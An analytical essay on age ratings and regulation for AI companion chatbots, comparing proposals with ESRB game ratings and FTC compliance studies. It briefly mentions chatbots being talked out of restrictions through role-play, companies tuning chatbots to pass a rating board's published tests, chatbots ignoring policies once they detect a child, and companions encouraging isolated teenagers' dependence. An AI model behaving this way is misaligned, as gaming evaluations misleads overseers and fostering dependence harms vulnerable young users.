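Australia uses co-regulation. Industry associations drafted codes under the Online Safety Act, and the eSafety Commissioner made them enforceable by registering them in September 2025. Since March 2026, companion chatbots have had to keep minors away from sexual content and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The codes give industry-written rules the legal force that the ESRB's rules never had, but they restrict dangerous content more than chatbots' imitation of friendship.

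In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority told the company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no effective way to keep children out. The authority did not need a law on AI companions because European privacy law already applied. When it fined the company €5 million in 2025, it found that the age checks were still inadequate. This suggests that even an order that effectively takes an app off the market may not be enough to get its age checks fixed.

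### Isolated teenagers

A ban could take away something that helps some teenagers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) gives the example of a family who decide that a chatbot lets an isolated teenager practice social interaction. The GUARD Act would override the family's decision.

Bernstein replies that young people with weak social skills are the most likely to retreat to chatbots and the least likely to seek the real contact they need. Bernstein argues that companions may relieve loneliness at first but make it worse with heavy use. If that is right, the teenagers who could gain most from a companion could also be hurt most by it. This is a good argument for limiting heavy use, but a weaker one for forbidding a few cautious conversations a week.

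New York's bill avoids part of the problem because it would still let a teenager ask a chatbot how to start a conversation with a classmate. But two of its rules could make a chatbot less helpful in a crisis. If a girl mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday, the chatbot could not use that information in a new session on Tuesday or ask how she was feeling unless she raised the subject. Oregon, by contrast, requires additional help for users who continue to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. New York could solve this by adding an exception for emergencies to the bill.

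### Definitions that cover ordinary assistants

The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill covered tutoring programs, coding assistants and shopping tools, none of which posed the dangers of a companion. The final definition is still broad. Supporters can reply that the bill bans features rather than the tools themselves. A homework helper does not need to claim feelings, remember a child's worries or present its assessment of an essay as a personal opinion.

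That reply works for some of the rules, but a history program that let pupils question Abraham Lincoln would seem to break the one against posing as a human character. "Flattery" is also undefined, and ordinary encouragement of the kind a teacher gives might count. Gluck told Levy that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can issue regulations to clarify this, but operators may have to comply before that happens.

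EFF makes a similar objection to the GUARD Act, warning that a sympathetic customer service bot might count as a companion. The bill excludes chatbots that can give only limited replies within a narrow purpose, so the warning applies mainly to bots that can also discuss other topics. EFF's stronger point is that a small developer facing penalties of $250,000 per violation under an uncertain definition may block everyone under 18. Supporters of the GUARD Act would accept that in a companion app, but not in an assistant that students use for homework.

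Writing for a technology trade association, Sepe (2026) proposed in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* that New York protect only children under 13. That would remove much of the burden on operators, but it would also remove protection for teenagers the same ages as Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine when they died.

### Teenagers who move to other services

Teenagers who lose a companion may look for one that ignores American law. Bernstein would address this through the companies that distribute apps. The law could require Apple and Google to remove from their American stores any companion that breaks the rules, wherever its developer is based, and payment companies could refuse to handle subscriptions. New York's bill also applies to operators outside the state if the user is physically in New York.

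These measures would make foreign apps harder to find and pay for. They would do less to restrict a free website, which needs neither an app store nor a payment company, or a model that a teenager downloads and runs at home. Bernstein accepts that some users will get through and says the purpose is to change most companies' incentives.

Bernstein similarly argues that a company that fails to install proper age checks breaks the law whether or not a particular child gets in, so it cannot blame teenagers who get around its checks. That assigns responsibility sensibly, but a 15-year-old who passes as an adult will still get all the adult companion's features.

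New York's rules have an advantage over the GUARD Act here, because they leave teenagers a legal chatbot to use. Teenagers who want help with chemistry and occasional reassurance have little reason to leave it for an unregulated service. But lawmakers were probably most worried about those who want a girlfriend that remembers yesterday's conversation, and they still have a strong reason to leave.

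## Can a chatbot be given an age rating?

Rating AI companions requires a dependable way to find out how they behave with teenagers. The ESRB rates video games mainly from publishers' descriptions of their own products, which is reasonable because a publisher can find out everything its programmers put into a game.

### How the ESRB rates a boxed game

The publisher fills in a questionnaire about the game's violence, sex, strong language, gambling and other relevant content. According to ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the answers must also cover context, rewards and how much control the player has, so it matters whether a player watches a murder, commits it or earns points for it. The publisher also sends a video of typical play, missions and cutscenes, and the video must include the most extreme content. The publisher must also disclose any relevant "locked out" material, which remains in the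 program but which players cannot normally reach.

At least three trained raters watch the video. In *Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance Before the U.S. Senate*, Vance (2006) described them as adults from New York City who worked part-time, most with some experience of children. They did not have to play games, and Vance thought a panel of only gamers would be biased. Raters are not allowed to have ties to the industry, and the ESRB keeps their names secret to protect them from outside pressure.

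Each rater recommends an age category and content descriptors. ESRB staff look for a majority and may compare the result with the ratings of similar games. When Vance testified, staff held further sessions if the raters disagreed too much. The publisher can accept the rating, or tone down the game and submit it again. In 2006 the publisher could also appeal to a panel of publishers, retailers and other professionals.

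The raters do not play a game before they rate it. According to ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this is because many games take 50 hours or more and players can take many different routes through them. Testers play many games after release to check what the publishers disclosed.

If a publisher withholds relevant information, the ESRB can correct the rating, have the publisher put new stickers on the boxes or recall the game, and impose a fine of up to $1 million. It can also refuse to rate the publisher's games, which would hurt most console publishers more than the fine because console makers do not accept unrated games.

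### The questionnaire for downloaded games

Having three people watch a video of each product was too slow for app stores, so in 2013 the ESRB and rating bodies in other countries launched the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a shared system for downloadable games and apps. The developer answers one multiple-choice questionnaire. Software then applies each rating body's rules to the answers and immediately produces a rating for each region, without anyone having to look at the product first.

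Patricia Vance of the ESRB told the game industry's trade association that the system had issued more than 20 million certificates to over 3 million developers (ESA's *Safer Internet Day Inside the Entertainment Software Rating Board with Patricia Vance*). ESRB testers check ratings after release and can have wrong ones corrected in the store, but with so many products they presumably test only a small share.

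A chatbot's developer could fill in a form like this. App Developer Magazine's *Apple age rating update* reports that Apple, which has its own rating system, already tells developers to count chatbot features when they answer its questions. But the developer may not be able to answer correctly. A game developer knows whether a game contains nudity because somebody had to draw it. A chatbot developer knows what instructions it gave the model and how the model behaved in tests, but this gives a much less complete picture of what the model might write.

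### What the ESRB does not rate

The ESRB labels a game's interactive elements separately from its age rating. One of these labels, "Users Interact", warns that players may be exposed to unfiltered material from other users. ESRB's *Ratings Guide* states that interactive elements "do not influence the rating assignment", so a game suitable for a six-year-old can keep its Everyone rating even if it lets strangers talk to the child.

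The board has long been open about this limit. An older notice, still found in Newegg's *ESRB Ratings*, warned buyers of online games that player-created material "has not been rated by the ESRB". Many multiplayer games carry a shorter warning that the ESRB does not rate online interactions.

Excluding players' conversations from a rating makes sense for games, where they are usually an extra and no publisher can disclose in advance what a stranger will type. The same exclusion would make a rating nearly useless for an AI companion, because conversation is the whole product. A board that rated only what the operator had fixed in advance could judge the menus, the artwork and the descriptions of ready-made characters, but not the replies.

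An operator has more control over its chatbot's replies than a game publisher has over what strangers say in online chat. The operator chooses the model, writes the model's instructions and can filter its output. So the ESRB's reason for excluding online chat does not fully excuse an operator from responsibility for its chatbot, though it does explain why the board's usual method would not work.

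The ESRB has rules for some apps whose content it cannot see in advance. Social media apps generally get a Teen rating if their community guidelines prohibit nudity and most graphic violence. Streaming apps usually get Teen as well, with the descriptor "Diverse Content: Discretion Advised". Dating apps get at least Mature. The ESRB's published examples do not include chatbots.

The rule for social media would suit chatbots poorly because it credits a company for having a policy, whether or not the chatbot follows it. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found that they could estimate a user's age but took no action when they identified a child, contrary to the companies' own policies.

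The rule for dating apps is more promising because the board can decide that an app for finding sexual or romantic partners is unsuitable for a 14-year-old without reading anyone's messages. It could rate an app that sells AI girlfriends the same way, by its purpose. That would not help with ChatGPT, which people use for chemistry homework as well as for comfort.

### Thompson's tests of game ratings

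Outside researchers have found gaps in the labels even for games, whose content stays fixed. Kimberly Thompson, who ran the Kids Risk Project at Harvard's School of Public Health, led the best-known studies. For *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games* (2004), Haninger and Thompson played a random sample of 81 of the 396 Teen-rated games released for the major American consoles by April 2001. They played each for at least an hour and compared the content they recorded with the descriptors on the box.

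| Content | Games in which they saw it | Games with a matching descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 79 | 77 |
| Blood | 34 | 22 |
| Sexual themes | 22 | 16 |
| Profanity | 22 | 14 |
| Alcohol, tobacco or other drugs | 12 | 1 |

Of the 81 games, 39 (48 percent) had content that could have justified a descriptor the ESRB had not assigned. The labels were very reliable for violence but almost useless for drugs.

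Thompson and two colleagues repeated the exercise with a random quarter of the 147 Mature-rated games for the consoles of the time. They found unlabeled content in 81 percent of the sample, according to Harvard's *Study finds M-rated video games contain violence, sexual themes, substances, and profanity* (2006). They concluded that parents could trust the descriptors listed for a game, but should not assume the list was complete.

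The ESRB disputed what these results meant. In 2004 a spokesman pointed to a survey in which 400 parents watched footage from 80 games and agreed with the ratings more than 75 percent of the time (GameSpot's *Study*). At a House hearing in June 2006, Vance said that Thompson had never shown the age ratings to be wrong and only wanted every kind of content listed, while the raters chose what was most important for parents to know (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Violent and Explicit Video Games*, 2006). Vance also considered Thompson's standards unusual, since an earlier study had classed 62 percent of the play in Pac-Man as violent.

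Vance was right about the age ratings. The ESRB now also states in its guide that descriptors are not a complete list of what a game contains, so a missing descriptor is not necessarily a mistake. But this does not answer Thompson's stronger complaint, which was that the researchers repeatedly found similar content with a descriptor in one game and none in another. They could not tell whether publishers had failed to disclose the content or raters had decided not to list it.

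The surveys in which parents agreed with the ratings are also weak evidence that a label covers all of a 50-hour game. Thompson told the committee that the ESRB had not published the surveys and, quoting a federal notice, that the parents had seen clips of only one or two minutes.

Thompson wanted the ESRB to play every finished game before rating it and still require publishers to disclose everything. Vance replied that playing for an hour, or even ten, would provide "no assurances whatsoever" that the board had seen all the relevant content. Haninger and Thompson's own results partly support Vance. In seven games, they did not come across content that the publisher had disclosed and the ESRB had listed in a descriptor, probably because it appeared after the first hour.

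But playing a game also catches content that the publisher's disclosure misses. In 2006 the ESRB raised its rating of The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion from Teen to Mature, partly because it had found more detailed blood and gore in the game after release. By then, shops had sold many copies with the Teen label. Administrators for PEGI, the European system, use both methods. They take information from the publisher and then play the game before they issue a final rating, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026).

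### The hidden scenes in San Andreas

The ESRB's most famous failure involved material that players could not have found through normal play. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006) recounts that Take-Two Interactive and its studio Rockstar Games submitted Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas in September 2004 and received a Mature rating. The disc also contained nude characters and an interactive sex scene that the developers had locked out but not deleted. In 2005 players released "Hot Coffee" online, a small program that unlocked the scene in the computer version. Console players eventually found ways to reach it too.

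The ESRB investigated and acted within 30 days. It changed the rating to Adults Only and had Rockstar tell shops to stop selling the game until they could put new stickers on their copies or exchange them for a version without the scene. It also began requiring publishers to disclose locked-out content and introduced the $1 million fine for the most serious failures to disclose. The companies later settled FTC charges that they had advertised the game's rating without telling buyers what was on the disc.

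Vance told senators that the episode proved how strong the board's enforcement was, while critics took it as proof that the ratings did not work. Both views had some basis. Few industry bodies have taken a best-selling product off the shelves, but the ESRB did so only after outsiders had found the scene and millions of people had bought the game. Vance conceded that there could never be a rating system "that would have discovered this content prior to the game's release".

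A board for AI companions would have this problem all the time. Users often try to talk chatbots out of their restrictions, and sometimes succeed with a role-play or an oddly worded request. As with Hot Coffee, the company did not mean anyone to see the result. But Rockstar could delete one scene and sell the rest of the game with its old rating, whereas a language model has no particular scene to delete. Its operator can retrain it or add a filter, and must then test it again without being sure that the problem has gone.

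A rating board would also find it harder to punish an operator for hiding content. Rockstar could have told the ESRB about the sex scene because somebody at the company had built it. An operator might honestly fail to disclose a reply that its chatbot had not yet produced. The board could more fairly demand the operator's test results and records of harmful conversations, and fine the operator for withholding them.

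### What a clean test can prove

A chatbot's replies depend on who is using it, which character it is playing and how long the conversation has lasted. They can also change overnight when the operator replaces the model. A ratings board could test only a tiny sample of the possible conversations, so even a perfect result would prove less than a parent might expect.

Suppose a board runs 3,000 test conversations with a companion and finds no harmful replies. The true rate of harmful conversations may still be above zero. If it were 0.1 percent, the chance that all 3,000 would be harmless is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So the board can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent. Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three", which puts this 95 percent upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure.

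On a service with 10 million conversations, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 10,000 harmful ones. This is an upper limit, so the real number could be far lower, or zero. To lower the limit to ten, the board would need 3 million tests without a harmful result.

By the same arithmetic, a chatbot that went wrong in one conversation out of a hundred would have practically no chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. A board could therefore identify bad companions with fairly few tests, but it would need a very large number to show that a good one was safe enough for millions of teenagers.

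The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of the real ones, which is probably its weakest assumption. Suppose one real conversation in a hundred is very long. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of these. Even if all 30 were harmless, the true rate of harm among long conversations could be almost 10 percent. If the board tested only short conversations, it would learn nothing directly about long ones.

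Long conversations are different because a language model bases each reply partly on the earlier exchanges. In a new chat, it has only its instructions and one message. After several weeks of role-play, it may also have a character's established habits, stored details about the user and hundreds of affectionate messages, all of which make another affectionate message more likely. A chatbot that refuses a request in a new chat may not refuse it after weeks of playing the user's devoted boyfriend.

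Some replies are also harmful only because of what came before them. "You can always talk to me instead" might be a kind thing to tell a teenager after one bad day, but it is much worse as the fortieth such message to someone who has stopped seeing friends. A tester who graded each reply separately could pass all forty. Megan Garcia's complaint about Character.AI concerned this kind of cumulative harm.

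Testers could keep accounts open for months, but the operator might change the model before they finished. They could save time by giving the chatbot an invented history with a teenager, or by having another language model play the teenager. Both methods are practical, but their results depend on how closely the invented teenager resembles a real one.

Updates are a smaller problem for games than for chatbots. A game's publisher knows what an update adds, and must resubmit the game if the update changes content that affects its rating. The ESRB also regularly retests games that change after release. A chatbot operator that switches to a new model has to run the tests again to learn whether anything relevant has changed, so a chatbot's rating would need to name the version tested and expire when the operator replaced that version.

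### Outside testers already rate companions

Despite these difficulties, Common Sense Media has been rating companions by testing them. Working with Stanford University researchers, it tested Character.AI, Nomi and Replika in April 2025 and judged companions of this kind an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. Its Youth AI Safety Institute gave ChatGPT for Teens the same verdict in 2026. These verdicts are in effect age ratings of 18, although Common Sense Media describes them as levels of risk.

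These ratings avoid much of the sampling problem because they are negative. A tester needs thousands of clean conversations to support a claim that harm is rare, but only a few bad ones to show that a safeguard does not work. For example, ChatGPT for Teens repeatedly failed to send parent alerts, which was enough to show that parents could not rely on them.

A positive rating would be harder to justify, though it need not promise complete safety. Crash ratings for cars come from a few standard collisions, and buyers can still use them to compare models. A board could similarly report how a companion behaved in a fixed set of conversations with simulated teenagers, some lasting weeks. Someone could check a claim like "refused sexual role-play in 2,990 of 3,000 attempts", but not the label Kevin Frazier suggests, "child-safe".

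Companies might train their chatbots to pass the rating board's test. If the board published its test conversations, a company could fix its chatbot's responses to those and little else. But companies would have trouble challenging an unfair result if they couldn't see the conversations. The board could publish its criteria and use new conversations for each test, as schools do with exams.

### Meta and the PG-13 label

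On October 14, 2025, Meta announced that it would use a rating parents already knew, the PG-13 film rating, to guide what teenagers saw on Instagram. PG-13 cautions parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. The policy also covered Meta's chatbots, which the company said should not give teenagers replies that "would feel out of place in a PG-13 movie", according to Quartz's *Instagram will let parents block their kids from talking to 'AI characters'*.

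The Motion Picture Association, which owns the PG-13 trademark, objected the same day. Two weeks later its lawyer demanded that Meta "immediately and permanently disassociate its Teen Accounts and AI tools" from the film ratings. *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'* (Ortutay, 2025) reported the association's argument that parents on its board watch a whole film and then discuss it, while Meta seemed to rely heavily on automated systems. Meta answered that it had only wanted to help parents understand its rules and had never meant to suggest the association had rated anything on Instagram.

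In December Meta changed its wording to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". Meta and the Motion Picture Association settled on March 31, 2026. Meta agreed to refer to PG-13 much less often and to add a disclaimer that the association had not rated or approved any of its content, according to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). Meta did not have to change its content rules.

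The association was protecting a valuable trademark, so it was hardly a neutral judge of Meta's safeguards. But it was right about the difference between the two systems. A film has an end, so a board can watch all of it. Like the game raters, the association does not rate material that users create.

Meta had used the PG-13 rating as a target for its chatbots, whereas ratings usually describe a finished product. That is a sensible way to write instructions for a model, and an outsider could test how often the model missed the target. But PG-13 is a poor target for a companion because film ratings deal with what appears on the screen, such as sex, violence and swearing. A chatbot could stay within PG-13 while telling a lonely 14-year-old every night that it loved him and could not bear to lose him. Meta then went beyond restricting content and barred teenagers from using its AI characters,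 which it described as a temporary pause while it built a version with parental controls (Meta, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, 2025).

### Rating features instead of replies

A board could rate how the operator designed the companion rather than try to predict its replies. The label might tell parents whether the companion remembers earlier conversations, offers romantic role-play, sends messages first or lets users create their own characters. Operators choose most of these features deliberately, so they can disclose them accurately. Outsiders can also check them quickly. A tester can mention an exam on Monday and see whether the chatbot brings it up on Tuesday, or close the app for three days and count the notifications.

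Such a label would also stay accurate for longer, because an operator can replace the model without changing the memory and notification features that the label describes.

Unlike the ESRB, PEGI decided in March 2026 to let a game's features affect its age rating, and since June 1 it has applied new criteria to newly submitted games. Besides its rule on loot boxes, they include these:

| Feature of the game | Minimum PEGI rating |
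|---|---|
| Rewards for coming back, such as daily quests | 7 |
| Players lose content or status they already have if they stay away | 12 |
| Offers that put pressure on players to pay, such as countdown timers | 12 |
| Players can chat with no blocking, muting, reporting or moderation | 18 |
| Purchases tied to cryptocurrency | 18 |

PEGI (2026) announced in June that it would gradually introduce the criteria for games rated through the IARC questionnaire and planned to start reclassifying some older games on October 1. Germany's separate rating body, the USK, made similar changes about two years earlier, after the country's youth protection law changed. European raters now rate some interactive risks, while the ESRB only labels them.

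PEGI's rules on how games get players to return are the most relevant to companions. According to Better Internet for Kids, PEGI found it difficult to define what makes a game addictive, since a player who spends hours on one may simply love it. It settled on a narrower distinction between rewards and punishments. A daily reward is acceptable for a seven-year-old, but taking away something the player has already earned is a punishment, which younger children do not understand. A ratings board could likewise distinguish a companion that greets a returning user warmly from one that complains of having been abandoned.

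German raters offered a lower age rating to games that kept spending off by default, but only one game qualified in two years. Operators of AI companions may be just as unwilling to turn off memory by default in exchange for a lower rating. California's Adam's Law instead requires them to keep memory off by default for children.

PEGI also has no record of which older games pressure players to return, so it cannot easily find the ones to reclassify. A new board for companions would need to ask from the start about every feature that might matter, including some that nobody yet considers a risk.

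Some features are harder to verify than notifications. An operator can remove romantic characters from its menu, but a user may still coax a general assistant into flirting, so the board would still have to sample replies. The same feature can also serve different purposes in different products. A tutor can use memory to recall which equations a student finds difficult, while a simulated girlfriend can use it to recall what made the student cry. A label that mentioned only memory would not distinguish the two, so it would have to describe combinations of features, such as memory together with romance and unprompted messages.

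The board would then have to assign an age to each combination. PEGI could choose 12 for lost rewards because it had reason to think younger children do not understand them. The board would find it harder to set a safe age for a companion that tells users it loves them, since adults become attached to these products too.

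## Did game companies and shops keep to the ratings?

Even an accurate rating does little good if the publisher advertises an M-rated game to 12-year-olds and shops sell it to them. The FTC checked for both problems more thoroughly than most industry promises are checked. Between 2000 and 2012, it read publishers' private marketing plans and repeatedly sent teenagers into shops to try to buy M-rated games.

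Lieberman's first complaint about the new ratings concerned the violence in the games, not how they were advertised or sold. Before Christmas 1996, he and Kohl held a press conference with a watchdog group, the National Institute on Media and the Family. Lieberman said that violent games taught children that "killing is cool and viciousness is a virtue", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Watchdog Group Sounds Warning on Video Games*. Greenberg (1997), in *Government Report 97*, quotes him as calling that season's games "more violent, more antisocial and generally more disgusting than ever". The two senators complained again a year later about War Gods and Duke Nukem 3D.

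Greenberg, writing for game developers, correctly answered that the industry had created ratings to inform parents, not to change what was in the games. The senators included Daggerfall in their list of the ten worst games, although it already had a prominent warning on the box and controls that let parents lock it. Its publisher had done what a rating system requires. A fairer test is whether companies advertised and sold games in line with the labels, and at first they did badly.

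### Marketing plans for M-rated games

President Clinton asked for a study in June 1999, six weeks after the shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, of whether film, music and game companies were promoting products to children that their own ratings marked as unsuitable for them. The FTC obtained marketing plans from 11 game publishers for more than 200 violent games, including most of the best-selling M-rated games of the previous three years. It accepted the ESRB's ratings and did not judge the games itself.

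Of the three industries, only the game industry already had a rule against this. Since 1995, the advertising code of its trade association, the Interactive Digital Software Association, had forbidden members to target advertising at people younger than a game's rating. In a 1998 letter, the association called the rule "important to the integrity of the rating system".

Publishers widely ignored the ratings in their marketing. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2000) concluded that they had targeted children under 17 with 83 of 118 violent M-rated games (70 percent). For 60 of the 83, at least one marketing plan expressly included children under 17 in the target audience. The plans for the other 23 didn't mention that age group but placed advertisements in magazines or television shows with many readers or viewers under 17. Ten of the 11 companies had at least one plan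 that expressly targeted boys under 17.

One marketing plan listed its audience as men aged 17 to 34 because of the M rating, but added that "the true target is males 12-34". A 1997 plan noted that the M rating might discourage parents and make it harder to place a commercial in children's programs. It still named boys aged 12 to 17 as the main audience, partly because younger viewers were easier to influence with television advertising.

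The FTC chose which games to study, so 70 percent is not an estimate for all M-rated games. Nearly all the plans also covered men over 17, which suggests that most publishers wanted a broad male audience and included children in it. But some people who wrote the plans clearly knew what the rating meant and worked around it. That would have been hard to prove from the finished advertisements alone. The FTC may learn as much about chatbot companies from the inquiry it opened in September 2025, if it gets similar documents.

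The console makers' power over publishers did not prevent any of this. In 1993, Howard Lincoln told senators that Nintendo could hold a licensee in breach of contract over an offensive advertisement. In the FTC's study, publishers expressly targeted under-17s with 72 percent of the M-rated console games, compared with 26 percent of the M-rated computer games, which did not require a license.

The FTC also read 18 months of issues of two game magazines, GamePro and Electronic Gaming Monthly, where about 60 percent of readers were 17 or younger. Sixteen companies had placed more than 200 advertisements for M-rated games in them. When a boy told another popular magazine that his parents would not let him buy the M-rated Resident Evil, the editor defended the parents and then suggested that the boy "find a pal who has Res Evil".

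The code did not cover toys. One company sold an action figure from a violent M-rated game in packaging marked for ages 4 and up. On the packaging, the company invited the child to play the game and offered free codes for it.

Children liked M-rated games. Only 7 percent of games had the rating, but in an FTC survey 24 percent of children aged 11 to 16 named at least one among their three favorites. Boys might have wanted these games without the advertising, so the survey does not show that the advertising worked.

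### The advertising code and its penalties

The trade association could seek fines or have a game's rating revoked, but apparently rarely did. When a publisher left the rating off a box, the association asked it to hold back further shipments and send stickers to shops. In the documents it received, the FTC found no case where breaking the rules on displaying ratings had led to a fine or a revoked rating.

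In the fall of 1999, the association set up an Advertising Review Council within the ESRB to enforce the code and a new set of principles, which took effect in January 2000. Publishers that obtained a rating agreed to follow the principles and cooperate with investigations. Their advertisements had to reflect a game's content and rating accurately and could not exploit the rating, a rule Lieberman had asked for in 1993.

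In 2000, the FTC recommended that the industries write clear limits on where companies could advertise, and that they monitor their members and punish violations. It did not ask Congress for a law, partly because of the First Amendment, but it wanted Congress to keep watching the industries.

A December 2001 follow-up found that film and game companies had improved their marketing, but shops had done little to stop selling M-rated games to children, according to Supermarket News' *Lieberman*. By the FTC's April 2007 review, ads for M-rated games were becoming rarer on television shows popular with teenagers, but not online.

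By then, the ESRB allowed such advertisements on websites where less than 45 percent of the audience was under 17. The FTC suggested that the ESRB was not adequately enforcing even this limit. The limit was easier for an outsider to check than the 1995 rule, though, because it did not depend on whom the publisher meant to reach.

The 2007 review also looked at viral marketing for the first time. Companies posted profile pages on MySpace and videos on YouTube for users to pass on to friends, and few of the profile pages displayed ratings prominently. The FTC also warned about mobile phone games, because their developers often did not seek ESRB ratings, and they licensed games to wireless carriers instead of selling them through shops.

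The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) was far more favorable. After reading publishers' internal documents and monitoring advertisements, the FTC found that the industry had not specifically targeted M-rated games at teenagers. Compliance with the code was high in all media, and the ESRB was enforcing it with fines and other sanctions. The FTC judged the game industry's code the strongest of the three. Mary Engle, who now promotes the chatbot initiative at BBB National Programs, contributed to the report.

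Compliance was high partly because the code was permissive. The FTC pointed out that publishers could still advertise on many television shows and websites popular with children. Its chairman, Jon Leibowitz, said it would be particularly important to address mobile gaming and other new technologies. Most wireless carriers did not use the ESRB's ratings, and the FTC could not tell how reliable the carriers' own ratings were. So, 14 years after the industry first wrote the rule, it was keeping its promise best for boxed games and conventional advertising.

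After that report, the FTC sent Congress no others on the subject up to 2013, and it has apparently published none since. There is no comparable public evidence on whether publishers have kept to the code in the era of social media and streaming.

### Sending teenagers into shops

The FTC tested sales by sending unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds undercover to try to buy products rated above their age. For the 2003 survey, according to the FTC, a contractor recruited teenagers to visit 899 theaters and stores in 39 states. They tried to buy M-rated games, tickets to R-rated films, R-rated films on DVD and music with a label warning of explicit content. (Theaters should not admit anyone under 17 to an R-rated film without a parent or guardian.) The teenagers also noted whether the clerk asked their age and whether the store displayed information about ratings.

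The table gives the percentage of teenagers who succeeded in buying each product.

| Survey | M-rated games | R-rated film tickets | R-rated DVDs | Music with a warning label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85 | 46 | not tested | 85 |
| 2001 | 78 | 48 | not tested | 90 |
| 2003 | 69 | 36 | 81 | 83 |
| 2006 | 42 | 39 | 71 | 76 |
| 2008 | 20 | 35 | about half | 56 |
| 2009 | 20 | 28 | 54 | 72 |
| 2010–11 | 13 | 33 | 38 | 64 |
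| 2012 | 13 | 24 | 30 | 47 |

Game shops were at first as bad as music shops but later became stricter than any of the others. In 2000, only 15 percent of game clerks asked the teenager's age. Shops' early promises evidently had little effect. Four retailers had already promised the ESRB that they would do their best not to sell M-rated games to under-17s, or had adopted similar restrictions, yet teenagers managed to buy these games in 64 of 79 attempts at those stores (81 percent).

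The improvement after that is too large to be explained by sampling error. The FTC survey of November 2010 to January 2011 included 278 attempts to buy games. If those visits were a random sample, the margin of error for the 13 percent figure would be about 4 percentage points either way.

All 278 attempts were at six big chains: Best Buy, GameStop, Kmart, Target, Toys "R" Us and Walmart. The four retailers that sold to 81 percent of teenagers in 2000 were presumably large chains too, so most of the improvement was probably real. A change in the kind of shop visited could still explain some of the fall. The FTC had noted in 2007 that national chains were improving the most, so small independent shops may have stayed laxer.

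Children could still get M-rated games even if most shops refused to sell to them. If each visit had an independent 13 percent chance of success, a teenager who tried five shops would have about a 50 percent chance of buying the game (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). Children could also use gift cards to buy games online, according to the 2009 review.

More important, most children did not buy games alone. *Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance* cites an FTC figure that adults took part in 83 percent of game purchases. The industry's representative told the U.S. Senate in 2001 that if a child owned an unsuitable game, a parent had probably bought it. Undercover shopping tests can show whether a store supports parents who object to a game, but not whether other parents buy it anyway.

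Parents became more familiar with the ratings. In 2000, 61 percent of parents knew that games had a rating system, and only 37 percent were more than slightly familiar with it. By the 2007 review, 87 percent knew of the ESRB's system, and more than seven in ten used it when a child wanted to play a game for the first time.

The FTC has apparently run no surveys since the one of April to June 2012, which it published in March 2013. The Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey* counts eight surveys since 2000. The ESRB still cites the 2013 result as evidence that its ratings work. It also says it carries out its own undercover checks twice a year with a council of retailers, but these are weaker evidence than a federal agency's checks because the ESRB runs the ratings itself.

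### Why compliance rose

At least five explanations are plausible: the threat of a law, the repeated federal checks, the ESRB's fines and advertising code, the console makers' control over publishing, and the small number of large shops. These factors did not all affect the same companies.

The ESRB could fine publishers but not shops. Its fines and code may well explain why publishers' advertising improved, but they cannot directly explain why clerks at Walmart began asking for identification. Console makers decided which games publishers could release, but they did not control who bought them. They did help indirectly by refusing unrated games, which meant that every console game had a rating for shops to enforce.

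Once every box had a rating, a chain could program its cash registers to respond to it. In 2000, one of the four retailers working with the ESRB had a register that prompted cashiers to ask for identification whenever they scanned an M-rated game. By 2009, nearly all the retailers in the FTC's review used such prompts. The prompts probably explain how a few big companies changed the behavior of thousands of clerks, most of whom had no reason to care about the ESRB, but not why the companies decided to use them.

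Fear of legislation is one likely reason. The threat that produced the ESRB had lapsed in 1994, but new ones followed. McCain and Lieberman proposed a common labeling system for all violent media, which opponents attacked as unconstitutional, according to *Senate Hearing 108-952*. Tocci (2008) describes a House bill that would have required raters to play every game "in its entirety", and several others that would have banned the sale of certain games to minors. Such bans threatened shops more than publishers. California passed one in 2005, but the courts stopped the state from enforcing it.

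Lieberman and Kohl also put pressure on shops directly. GameSpot's *US senators send letter to video game retailers* reported that they wrote to 34 chains to criticize those that ignored the ratings, although the letter did not mention legal consequences. In *Video Game Violence*, Kohl credited the senators' "insistence" for both the ratings and the rules against targeting children. The Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games* reports a rival explanation from the retailers' trade body, which credited the industry's own investment. Both Kohl and the trade body had an obvious interest in the explanations they gave.

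The Supreme Court's decision of June 2011 provides a rough test of whether shops kept to the ratings only from fear of legislation, because it struck down California's ban and made similar laws very unlikely. If they had, sales to teenagers might have risen again. Instead, the rate of such sales was 13 percent both shortly before the decision and a year after it. The threat of legislation was evidently not necessary to keep compliance high in the short run. It may still have been necessary to get the chains to install the prompts, which they had little reason to remove a year later.

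There is some evidence that the FTC's checks mattered. The agency published results for each chain by name, and in 2009 it singled out Toys "R" Us for refusing only 56 percent of underage shoppers, when the average was 80 percent. In the next survey, the chain refused about 90 percent. The improvement would fit an effect of public embarrassment, but the sample was only 31 visits, and a chain with an unusually bad result will often do better the next time by chance.

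The frequency of FTC checks can't explain why shops turned away more teenagers for games than for music, since the FTC checked music just as often. In 2009, music shops sold to 72 percent of teenagers. The size of the chains can't explain the difference between products either, since the same chains sold several kinds. In 2008, according to the FTC, Best Buy turned away 80 percent of teenagers who wanted an M-rated game but only 38 percent of those who wanted an R-rated DVD. In 2012, Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy a game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51 percent of those who tried to buy one.

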